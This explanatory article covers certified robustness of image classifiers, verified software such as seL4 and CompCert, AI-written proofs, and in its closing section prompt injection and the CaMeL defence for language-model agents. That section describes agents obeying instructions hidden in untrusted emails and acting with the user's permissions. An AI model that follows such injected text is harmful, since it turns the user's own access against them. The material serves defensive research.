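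Those bounds happen to be exact, but the same rule gives a loose range of −2 to 2 for x − x, which is always 0. The two copies of x have weights 1 and −1, and the rule drops the minus sign and adds their radii to get 2. This loses the fact that the two copies move together. A real network contains many such sums, because each brightness value feeds many neurons whose outputs later layers recombine.

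To certify a picture, the program applies the same rule to the correct label's score minus each other label's score. If every difference has a lower bound above zero, the correct label always scores highest. Training on interval bounds favours weights that keep the intervals narrow, which restricts what the network can compute.

Training with tighter bounds often doesn't produce better networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Mao and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 35.28% with plain intervals and 32.59% with a method that tightens them. The usual explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss jump about as the weights change, which makes it harder to minimize.

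The best recent methods mix both stand-ins:

> training loss = (1 − α) × loss under an attack + α × interval loss

This mixture is no longer an upper bound, so training with it does not prove that the classifier is robust. A separate, sound verifier has to prove that after training.

### Why exact checking is hard

Interval bounds can fail to certify a picture even when the network is robust there. An exact verifier would always determine whether the network is robust, but ReLU makes exact verification slow. If a neuron's input is positive for every allowed version of the picture, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and if the input is always negative, ReLU outputs zero. Either way, the verifier can replace the neuron with a simple linear rule. If the input could have either sign, the verifier must check both cases. Each combination of cases is easy to check, but 50 undecided neurons give 2^50 combinations,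 about a million billion.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that no shortcut is likely to work for all networks, because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Let an input of 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then

> 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 if at least one of a, b and c is true, and 0 if none is. One such expression can represent each condition in a list, with 1 − a in place of a wherever the condition mentions "not a". A final layer adds them up, and extra neurons deal with inputs between 0 and 1. Asking whether any allowed input brings the total to its maximum is then the same as asking whether all the conditions can hold at once. That puzzle, known as 3-SAT, is a standard NP-hard problem, so a verifier that was fast and exact on every network would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

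Networks from certified training are much easier to verify than the worst case. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) used a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes to run an exact solver on small networks that classify handwritten digits. The solver hit its one-hour limit on networks from ordinary and adversarial training but finished on those from certified training.

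Checking a network can still take longer than training it. Melis and colleagues attack each picture and, if the attack fails, try a series of verifiers from the fastest to the exact one, for at most 1,000 seconds per picture. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, training took about seven hours and checking took three days. At 8/255, checking took only ten hours. One likely reason is that their training loss at 8/255 gave the interval term 50 times as much weight, which makes the network easier to certify with fast methods. Exact verification has had more success with much smaller networks, such as those for aircraft collision avoidance.

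### The price on CIFAR-10

Melis and colleagues provide an unusually well-controlled measurement. They used a "teacher" network that had been trained against attacks to train a "student" with the same seven-layer design. The student's loss combines an attack term, which rewards it for giving an attacked picture the same label probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered one, with an interval term, which makes it easier to certify. Mao and colleagues report how the same design performs after ordinary training, which provides the third system needed to calculate the capability lost to formal guarantees.

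All figures below are percentages. "Under attack" means accuracy measured against AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. All radii are measured in the ℓ∞ norm. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Pictures and radius | Ordinary, clean | Teacher, clean | Student, clean | Teacher, under attack | Student, under attack | Student, certified |
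|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50 | 99.47 | 99.25 | 98.97 | 98.55 | 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50 | 99.43 | 98.85 | 93.83 | 94.64 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 88.67 | 79.21 | 72.41 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 73.55 | 53.69 | 41.99 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 46.78 | 40.06 | 33.16 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

In every row, requiring a proof of robustness lowers clean accuracy more than robustness itself does. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, robustness lowers clean accuracy by 17.7 points and the proof lowers it by another 19.9. At 2/255 the drops are 2.6 and 9.5 points. On MNIST they total less than 0.7 points.

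The split between the property and the proof depends on which tested network is used as the intermediate comparison. Mao and colleagues report another adversarially trained network of this design with 78.95% clean accuracy and 42.48% accuracy under attack at 8/255, both higher than the teacher's. With that network in the formula, the property accounts for 12.3 points of the lost clean accuracy and the proof for 25.3.

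In exchange for those points, the proof removes most of the uncertainty about robustness. At 8/255, the verifier certified none of the teacher's first ten pictures within the time limit, so the researchers recorded the teacher's certified accuracy as roughly zero. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from near zero to 41.99%. The student's lies between 35.84% and 36.69%, which leaves 85 of the 10,000 test pictures in doubt. The teacher stays ahead of the student unless a better attack breaks at least 530 more of the teacher's pictures. If the attack broke a total of 615 more, the student would be certain to do at least as well as the teacher. Whether such an attack will turn up is a matter of judgement, though researchers have broken many earlier defences that had passed their tests.

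Networks tested against attacks have reached much higher robust accuracy than networks with certified guarantees. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores entries with AutoAttack, and in 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues raised its CIFAR-10 record at 8/255 to 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list at this radius is 40.39%, about 33 points lower, with a clean accuracy of 54.84%. SortNet achieved it with an unusual design that limits how fast the network's output can change.

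Only part of that gap comes directly from the proof. The record network is also far larger than the seven-layer design and was trained on many extra synthetic images. The need for a proof contributes indirectly too, by keeping developers away from the large networks that have helped tested robustness most. Certified training has trouble with these networks because the error in interval bounds grows exponentially with the number of layers. De Palma and colleagues write that the gap between the best tested and the best certified defences has severely limited the use of certified ones.

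Certified accuracy has improved more at small perturbation radii than at large ones. Much of the claimed advantage of recent methods disappeared when Mao and colleagues tuned every method equally. At a radius of 8/255, well-tuned interval training, introduced in 2018, certifies 35.28% of CIFAR-10 images, and the 2026 student model certifies only half a point more. At 2/255, the improvement is 9 points, from 55.99% to 65.08%.

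Training for certified robustness can occasionally improve robustness to tested attacks. On MNIST, at a perturbation radius of 0.3, the student withstands attacks slightly better than its teacher. De Palma and colleagues found that a carefully tuned interval term prevents catastrophic overfitting in common settings. On CIFAR-10 at large radii, shallower networks trained for a long time with pure interval training withstood attacks better than those trained against ten-step PGD.

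### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids tracing bounds through the layers and so works with networks of any design. A program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every brightness value, classifies all the copies and returns the most common answer. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets that answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if p is above one half, no alteration with an ℓ2 size below

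> R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve to its left.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. Altering the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. The winning answer loses votes fastest when a flat boundary separates it from the other answers and the attacker pushes the cloud straight towards that boundary. If 90% of the cloud is on the winning side, the cloud's centre is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the boundary. A push of 0.64 then puts the centre exactly on the boundary and leaves the winning answer with half the votes.

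The program can only estimate p by sampling, so it uses a lower bound that has a small chance, often 0.1%, of being too high. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all agree, the lower bound on p is about 0.9993, so R cannot exceed 3.2σ. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises only to 3.8σ.

A larger radius therefore requires more noise, and noise hides detail that the classifier needs. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports certified accuracies on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The first three rows come from earlier work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, in which a diffusion model removes as much noise as it can before an ordinary classifier labels the picture.

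| Noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 80.4 | 70.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| σ chosen per picture | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Without added noise, the classifier inside this system correctly labels 88.6% of unaltered pictures, so the guarantee at σ = 0.5 lowers accuracy by about 14 points. The zeros come from the sampling limit (0.25 × 3.2 = 0.8) and do not mean that anyone found an attack.

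The last row shows the new method, in which a second smoothed network chooses the noise level for each picture. The program also certifies that this choice stays the same for nearby pictures. At radii from 0.5 to 1.5, the method certifies roughly one and a half times as many pictures as the previous best way of varying the noise. But a fixed σ of 0.5 does slightly better at every radius up to 1.5, and the new method beats it only at a radius of 2.

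### The cost of sampling

Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 passes through the network to certify one ImageNet picture. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) puts this at about 110 seconds per picture on the hardware of the time, or over 1,500 hours for the 50,000 validation pictures. Standard smoothing with a diffusion model still takes 14 seconds for a small CIFAR-10 picture, using 10,000 noisy copies and a newer processor. A self-driving car could not wait that long, although the work can be split across many processors.

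To save time, *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) trained a second network to predict the result of the sampling. Its predictions overestimated the radius for about a fifth of test pictures, typically by around 30%, which made the guarantees for those pictures false.

Park and colleagues correct the second network's predictions of p by comparing them with real sampling on held-out pictures, then subtracting a fixed safety margin from every later prediction. Certifying a picture now takes one pass, and on four datasets the certified accuracy stays within 0.84 points of sampling with 10,000 copies. Preparing the second network takes a lot of computation, so the method saves computation overall only after 50,000 to 100,000 pictures.

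The guarantee is weaker, however. In the main comparison, it may fail with a probability of 25% for both the new method and the sampling methods, although the researchers also tried stricter settings. It also assumes that future pictures resemble the held-out ones, and an attacker has every reason to supply pictures that don't. The theorem guarantees that the slow, sampled classifier gives the same answer throughout the radius, but it doesn't guarantee this for the fast network, whose answers a user would get.

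### A score that rewarded easy pictures

Many papers on smoothing summarise their results as the average certified radius, counting misclassified pictures as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that this score mostly rewards improvement on pictures that are already easy.

This follows from the formula for R. With σ = 0.5, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy picture adds 0.38 to its radius. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.76 on a hard picture adds only 0.35, although the first change is barely noticeable and the second turns an even chance into a fairly reliable answer. A classifier that labels everything "cat" is useless, but no alteration changes its answer, and its certified radius on real cats grows without limit as the number of samples increases.

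The researchers found that existing training methods had raised the average radius while consistently making networks less robust on hard pictures. They then reached the best average radius on CIFAR-10 with tricks such as discarding the hard pictures from training. They suggest replacing the average radius with the distribution of p over all the test pictures. The certificates were always valid, but some of the apparent progress was not the kind most users would want.

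### Lipschitz networks

A third approach builds the guarantee into the network's design. A function is K-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. Suppose a two-label classifier outputs "cat" when its score is positive, and a picture scores 0.3. If K = 1, no alteration smaller than 0.3 can reduce the score to zero. In general, the certified radius is the size of the score divided by K. The calculation takes one pass through the network, needs no sampling and has no chance of failure.

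It is useful only if the network has a small K that someone can calculate. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid K, but often one too large to be useful. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, which would shrink the radius in the example to 0.0003. Designers therefore use layers that preserve distances, mainly orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length.

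Keeping matrices orthogonal during training used to be so slow that most of these networks had at most 32 million parameters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) found a faster way to update the matrices and trained networks with up to two billion parameters. Each block rotates the data, shifts some of it by one position so that neighbouring parts of the image mix, and takes the absolute value of some entries.

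On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt network has a clean accuracy of 57.0% and certifies 41.2% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. A separate network, trained for a radius of 1, has a clean accuracy of 41.0% and certifies 22.4%. The ordinary classifier used for the smoothing results above gets 88.6%, and AlexNet got about 59% in 2012.

These radii are small for large pictures. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values. An attacker who spread an ℓ2 change of 36/255 evenly over them could move each by less than a tenth of one brightness level, and with a radius of 1 by about two thirds of a level. (Concentrated on a few pixels, the same budget buys a visible change.)

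At a radius of 1, smoothing certifies 52.4% of pictures, more than twice as many as LipNeXt. Hu and colleagues reply that a smoothing certificate can be false, which they consider unacceptable in security-critical uses, and that smoothing takes so much computation that most evaluations have used at most 1,000 test pictures. LipNeXt's accuracy still rises slowly with size: doubling the network from one to two billion parameters added 0.9 points of certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 and 1.3 points at a radius of 1. BRONet, an earlier design with 86 million parameters, already certified 40.7% at 36/255 when trained with extra synthetic pictures, so adding data may be a more efficient way to improve accuracy than adding parameters.

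### Whether robustness has to reduce accuracy

Researchers disagree about how much of the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that some of it can be inherent in the data. Their example is the kind of data described earlier, in which many weak clues together identify the label but an attacker can shift them all at once. It also has one strong clue, which is right with probability q and which the attacker cannot change. They proved that a classifier with an error rate of e on unaltered pictures has an accuracy under attack of at most

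> e × q / (1 − q)

If the strong clue is right 95% of the time, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be at most 19% accurate under attack. A classifier that relies only on the strong clue is 95% accurate with or without an attack. No amount of data or computing power removes this tradeoff, because the most accurate way to label these pictures is also vulnerable to attack.

Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that robust classifiers lose accuracy because of their training methods, since real pictures don't seem to make the loss unavoidable. In CIFAR-10, the two most similar training pictures from different classes are an ℓ∞ distance of 0.21 apart, nearly seven times the usual radius of 8/255. When classes are more than two radii apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust on those pictures by giving any altered picture the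 label of the nearest original, because a picture altered within the radius is always closer to its own original than to one from another class.

Both results can be true, because the first describes a possible kind of data and the second describes pictures that people have collected. But the second result doesn't show that anyone can find such a classifier. For example, copying the label of the nearest known picture works perfectly on the collection but poorly on new pictures. Yang and colleagues found that robust training methods often do much better on training pictures than on test pictures, so robust learning may require more data.

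Bartoldson and colleagues found evidence that partly supports each side. Larger networks and more synthetic data improved both clean and robust accuracy, as Yang's argument would suggest. However, their projections level off at about 90% robust accuracy, and they estimated from a small test that people also reach only about 90% on attacked pictures. At 8/255, some alterations change what the picture shows, so its original label no longer fits.

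Even if Tsipras and colleagues were entirely right about photographs, their theorem could explain only the accuracy lost to robustness itself, not the further loss from certifying it. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, robustness itself accounted for 2.6 of the 12 points lost.

### Whether a certificate makes a system secure

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these certificates do not yet provide security, even if a developer accepts the loss of capability. Researchers compute certified accuracy using the correct labels, but a deployed system receives pictures without labels. Its certificate therefore gives a distance within which the classifier's answer stays the same, whether or not that answer is right. They describe a classifier that gives the same label a probability of 0.75 for every picture, which means it can certify every picture without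 the certificates carrying any useful information.

If an attacker alters a photograph of a stop sign so that it falls far enough inside the region the classifier labels "speed limit", the altered picture gets a valid certificate for the wrong label.

How much this matters depends on whether the attacker's changes stay within the certified radius. Suppose an attacker can alter a picture by at most 0.5, and the system computes a certified radius of 0.6 for the picture it receives. The original is within 0.5 of that picture, so the classifier would have given the original the same label, and the attack has failed. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee works this way against a bounded attacker, but they object that real attackers need not keep to any bound.

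An attacker can also choose a kind of change the certificate does not measure. Rotating a picture slightly changes many brightness values a lot, so a small-radius certificate is unlikely to cover it. Switching between the two standard distances also matters. Cullen and colleagues show that an ℓ2 certificate of radius R on a picture with d values covers ℓ∞ changes only up to R/√d. For a 224-by-224 photograph and R = 1, that is about two thirds of one brightness level, far below the 8 levels researchers usually allow on CIFAR-10.

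Two further risks come from how people use certificates. A certificate shows where adversarial examples cannot be, and Cullen and colleagues showed in earlier work that this information helps attackers search elsewhere. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access. They also worry that users who see the word "guarantee" will neglect other protections, and they argue that this false confidence could outweigh the benefit of a partial improvement.

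Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend the practice in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (ℓp is the family of distances that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞.) They regard resistance to small alterations as a minimum requirement for using a model where security matters. A classifier that fails when every pixel changes imperceptibly is not ready for real attackers, who may do much worse. They also point to growing evidence that this kind of robustness has benefits beyond resisting attacks. The results of Mao and colleagues give some support to this claim, since they suggest that certified training may help networks handle pictures unlike their training data.

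The minimum-requirement argument supports requiring robustness more strongly than it supports requiring a proof of robustness. A developer can use strong attacks to test a network's resistance to small alterations and keep a more accurate network, as the teacher in the CIFAR-10 comparison shows. The proof adds protection against attacks within the radius that nobody has found yet. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that protection covers 36% of pictures, and the certified network makes about 20 more errors per 100 unaltered pictures. It would therefore suit only a system whose operators fear a rare, deliberate attack much more than everyday mistakes.

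## Verified software: from the seL4 kernel to proofs written by AI

Certified training makes an image classifier less accurate because it changes what the network learns, but engineers can prove that ordinary software meets its specification without changing the instructions the computer executes. The proof mostly takes labour, and AI has started to reduce how much is needed.

### How a program is verified

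Verifying a program means proving that its code meets its specification for every permitted input. A proof checker then rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules of logic.

Suppose a programmer wants a routine that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order:

> output[i] ≤ output[i + 1] for every neighbouring pair

If the specification for a sorting routine requires only that the output be in ascending order, a routine that always returns an empty list meets it. If the programmer adds that the output must be as long as the input, a routine can still turn [3, 1, 2] into [0, 0, 0]. If every output number must also occur in the input, it can still return [1, 1, 1]. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

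With that added, the programmer can prove that a real sorting routine is correct. Insertion sort takes the input numbers one at a time and puts each into a working list, just before the first number that is larger. The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that stays true throughout. Here the invariant is that after k steps, the working list is in ascending order and contains exactly the first k input numbers. This holds at the start, when the list is empty. Each step preserves it, because everything before the new number is no larger, everything after it is larger, and no number is lost. When the input runs out, the invariant is the same as the specification. The argument works for lists of any length.

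With proof assistants such as Isabelle, Rocq and Lean, someone writes out the proof in detail. With tools such as Dafny and Verus, the programmer supplies hints, mainly loop invariants, and an automatic solver completes the proof. *SWE-Proof* notes that the solvers are faster but leave the programmer stuck when they time out.

In both cases, finding the proof is hard but checking it is easy, so the person or program that finds it doesn't have to be reliable. Martin Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses of language models, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. Users still have to trust the checker, so its core is usually kept small.

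### The seL4 kernel

The kernel of an operating system controls the hardware and keeps programs apart, so an error in it can undermine everything that runs on top. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that provides only basic services such as memory management, message passing and access control. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its C code always behaves as an abstract specification requires. The proof implies, for example, that the kernel never crashes.

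The seL4 proof initially assumed that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware were correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe later proofs in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. One shows that the binary code the processor runs correctly implements the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. Others cover how the kernel enforces access rights and how information flows between programs.

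Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives the kernel's size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. The original proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and left out the assembly and the code that starts the kernel. The proof was 200,000 lines long, about 27 for every line of verified code. Design, documentation, programming and proof took about 25 person-years, which works out to fewer than two lines of finished kernel per person per working day. That total includes research and new tools that later projects could reuse. Verification accounts for roughly 20 of the 25 person-years.

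Proving seL4 correct slowed it very little. According to the project's history on the seL4 website, the goal was to be at most 10% slower than the fastest kernels of the time, and seL4 ended up faster than other kernels in the L4 family. In the developers' first published measurement, seL4 took 224 processor cycles to send a message from one program to another. OKL4, an unverified L4 kernel, took 206 with hand-written assembly and 756 with ordinary C code. seL4's 224-cycle result used a specially optimized route through the kernel, which the team proved correct later.

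The developers did give up features to make verification tractable. But microkernels are meant to be small, so related microkernels that are unverified also lack most of what Linux offers. Comparing seL4 with them therefore comes close to isolating the effect of the proof, which took a very large amount of labour but barely slowed the kernel.

seL4's own developers estimated that it cost an order of magnitude less than traditional certification, which relies on documents, reviews and tests and is the usual alternative for critical software. The saving applies only to buyers who would otherwise have paid for certification, and most software is never certified.

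### The CompCert compiler

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. A bug in the compiler can make a correct program give wrong answers, and reading the program won't reveal the cause. CompCert is a compiler for most of the C language, with a proof that the instructions it produces behave as the original program prescribes. The proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

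This proof makes the compiled programs somewhat slower. Compilers speed programs up by rearranging them, and CompCert has fewer rearrangements because each one in its verified part needs a proof. The computer scientist John Regehr calls it "lightly optimizing" compared with GCC and Clang, two widely used compilers. Xavier Leroy, CompCert's main developer, reported in 2009 that on a small set of test programs, its output ran about 7% slower than GCC's at the first optimization level and 12% slower at the second, but more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimized output.

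Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, measured what users gain from verification. They wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiled version gave a different answer from the others, its compiler was probably wrong. The method works only if each program has a single correct meaning, so Csmith had to avoid the 191 kinds of operation whose behaviour the C standard leaves undefined.

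Over three years the researchers reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the system that Clang is built on. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning. For example, one version of GCC compiled a comparison incorrectly, so that 1 tested as greater than 255.

CompCert had errors too, but in different places. Six were in its front end, which reads the C code and was not yet covered by the proof. Two more came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the rule that a certain number has to fit into 16 bits. CompCert produced instructions with larger numbers, and the next program in the chain rejected them. Leroy then extended the proof to part of the front end. Csmith found no bugs in the middle of CompCert, where the optimizations happen, though it had found bugs in that part of every other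 compiler. By early 2011 the researchers had tested CompCert for about six years of processor time, and its development version was the only compiler in which they could no longer find mistranslations.

For a developer who fears such errors, it may be better to compare CompCert with GCC with its optimizer turned off. Yang and colleagues quote an industry observer who says that software vendors often turn off the optimizer for one or two files to get around compiler errors. Doing so slows the code far more than switching to CompCert would, at least on Leroy's figures, and provides less protection. Csmith still found 4 bugs in GCC and 19 in LLVM with optimization turned off.

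### Verified cryptography

Proof is attractive for cryptographic code because the code's specification is a short piece of mathematics and its errors can be too rare for tests to find. Encryption programs work with numbers hundreds of digits long, which they store in 64-bit pieces. Suppose a multiplication routine loses a carry only when every bit of one piece is 1. A random input triggers the error about once in 2⁶⁴ attempts. By the rule of three, showing that errors are rarer than that would take about 5.5 × 10¹⁹ tests without a failure, or some 1,750 years at a billion tests per second. An attacker who knows about the error can immediately construct an input that triggers it.

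Verified code of this kind is now widely used and can be faster than the code it replaced. In 2024 Amazon reported that new, formally verified code for RSA, a common method of signing messages, produced 33% to 94% more signatures per second on its Graviton2 processors, depending on key length. The speedup came from tuning the code to the processor. Heavily tuned assembly code is hard to review, so engineers would hesitate to rely on it without a proof.

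Microsoft is verifying parts of its SymCrypt library with Lean. In slides that Lean (2026) published in June, Son Ho of the SymCrypt project says, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

### Proofs written by AI

Results published in February 2026 were much less encouraging than Ho's remark. *AlgoVeri* (2026) asked models to write classical algorithms and prove them correct. After up to eight rounds of repair, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded on 43% of tasks in Dafny and 12% in Verus and Lean. Earlier tests had given success rates above 80% for Dafny, but the paper attributes those rates to a large number of very easy tasks.

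VeriContest, a benchmark from May, showed that GPT-5.5 had much more difficulty writing proofs than writing code. The benchmark contains 946 programming-contest problems, each with an expert-reviewed specification. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92% of them from the description. When given the specification and correct code and asked only for the proof, it succeeded on 14%. By October, researchers had published *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026).

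In the same month, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a far larger project. Anthropic and the company Theorem used the model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually feeds random data to popular libraries and checks for crashes. Each test already contains a short program that passes the data to the library. The researchers asked Claude to prove that this program does not crash on any input, including those the tests had not tried.

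EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 of these test programs exit normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The guarantee applies to programs compiled for RISC-V processors, running as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory on a mathematical model of Linux. Rocq's core checker confirmed the proofs. Where Claude found a bug, it fixed the code first, so the proofs apply to the repaired version.

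*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof in a few weeks, 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. Line counts are a poor measure of difficulty, and the seL4 proof establishes much more about each line of code. Still, no team of people could have written so much in that time.

The specification was easy to write because "does not crash" means the same thing for every library. It is also weak, since an image decoder that returned a black square for every file would satisfy it. Anthropic could not prove some of its targets, and is publishing those specifications along with other materials so that outsiders can check the work.

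Most desktop computers and servers do not use RISC-V processors, so they run a different compiled version of each library from the one in the proof. Many use x86 processors, which have a more complicated instruction set. On October 30, the security company Zellic announced what it believes is the first published proof covering everything a Linux process does when it runs a complete 64-bit x86 program. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, says that the project combined frontier models with expert guidance. Like the later seL4 proofs, Zellic's proof covers the compiled binary, so it doesn't require anyone to trust a compiler.

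### Errors in AI-written specifications

Once AI can write the proofs, most of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. *SWE-Proof* measured this on 500 real faults in Python projects, using Claude Opus 4.8. Giving the model a correct formal specification raised the share of faults it fixed from 85% to 95%, but when it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one.

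The researchers also audited the model's specifications by looking for wrong programs that would satisfy them, and only 56% of the specifications passed. Those that failed usually covered only part of the required behaviour. The researchers report elsewhere that specifications failed the audit for 51% of the faults the model fixed and 92% of those it did not. Those figures would put the overall pass rate below 50%, so the two results probably count different things.

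One of the 500 faults shows how easily this happens. A plotting program cut off parts of a graph because it calculated the frame from a simplified set of points. An obvious specification, that the frame must contain every point, is too weak because a frame far larger than the graph would also meet it. The correct one also requires each side of the frame to touch a point.

Specifications can be missing altogether without anyone noticing. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) ran an existing method for generating verified Python code with Claude Opus 4.7. On one set of simple tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but about 95% of those contained no statement of what the result should be. The verifier had checked mainly that the programs were well formed and would finish. The method's own examples also lack such a statement, so the model was following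 instructions. The 99.1% figure is misleading because a reader would naturally take it as the share of programs proved correct.

The researchers' own system, which requires every program to refer to a separate specification, did much better. Even so, on two sets of Rust tasks, 11% and 15% of its verified programs failed hidden tests. Faulty specifications are the most likely reason, although errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust could explain some failures.

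A model that sees the code while it writes the specification can also copy the code's mistakes. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a description in ordinary language together with an incorrect program. Only about a quarter of the programs received a specification that was free of syntax errors and matched the description. Specifications that accepted the incorrect program were less common, but they more often described what the faulty code did than required too little.

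To catch bad specifications, VeriContest supplies deliberately wrong answers that a good specification must reject. Another method is to break the program with one small change at a time and measure how often the verifier rejects the altered version. *Spec-Harness* (2026) applied this to a routine that swaps capital and small letters. An exact specification scored 0.94. An AI-written one scored 0.36 because it covered only small letters and accepted any capital letter as the output. An empty specification still scored 0.09, because the verifier failed to prove an unrelated check in one of the altered programs.

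People can also review specifications, which are usually much shorter than proofs. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) used AI agents to build verified checkers and had people and independent reviewers go over every specification. The reviews found defects, some of them in the published standards the agents had worked from. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recommends random testing of specifications as well, and warns against letting AI write both the specification and the proof without special care.

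### Hardware and timing

Real machines can behave in ways that a proof's model of them omits. The seL4 proof assumes that memory keeps whatever the kernel stores in it. In 2014, researchers showed that rapidly and repeatedly reading one row of some memory chips can change bits in neighbouring rows, an effect known as Rowhammer. A malicious program could use it to alter the kernel's data even if the kernel's code is correct.

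Most specifications also leave out time. Suppose a login program compares an eight-letter password with the stored one letter by letter and stops at the first difference. It always gives the right answer, so it meets any specification that covers only answers. But a guess with a correct first letter takes slightly longer to fail. Someone who can measure the delay can find the letters one by one in at most 8 × 26 = 208 attempts, instead of up to 209 billion. Engineers call this kind of leak a side channel. seL4's information-flow proof covers data that programs pass through memory and other storage, but not timing.

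Cryptographers deal with part of the problem by adding a second property to the specification, which requires that neither the order of the instructions nor the memory addresses they use depend on any secret. A login program with this property compares all eight letters every time, so it is slightly slower than one that stops early. The slowdown comes from the property and would exist even without a proof.

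Even this property holds only if the description of the processor is accurate. In 2018 researchers published Spectre, a group of attacks on processors that guess which instructions will come next and start on them early. The processor discards the results of wrong guesses, but they leave traces in its fast memory, and a program can time its own memory accesses to read secrets from those traces. In 2022 researchers published Hertzbleed, an attack that exploits the way many processors change their clock speed according to the power they draw, which depends slightly on the data. They recovered secret keys from code that ran the same instructions whatever the key was.

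## Language-model agents with proved limits on information flow

One of the seL4 proofs covers how information flows between programs, and researchers have applied the same idea to AI agents. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as email, files or a bank account, on a user's behalf. The proofs for agents cover the ordinary software that carries out the model's requests, so they hold even when someone has fooled the model.

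### Prompt injection

When an agent reads an email from a stranger that contains something resembling an instruction, the model may follow it as though the user had written it, and the agent then acts with the user's permissions. This is called prompt injection. Simon Willison, the programmer who named it, explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that it happens because the model receives the user's request and the untrusted text as one stream of tokens. He knew of no reliable way to make a model obey one part and treat the other only as data.

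Running the agent in an isolated environment is only a partial solution, because the agent needs access to the mailbox to do its job, and a harmful action may require only the permissions the user gave it.

### Separating planning from reading

Willison proposed in 2023 that an agent should use two models, one to plan and one to read. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues built on this in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced a system called CaMeL. It works in five steps:

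1. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, but none of the user's emails or files. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools. The answer goes into a variable that the planning model never reads.
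4. The interpreter keeps a record for every value of where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. If the call would break the policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

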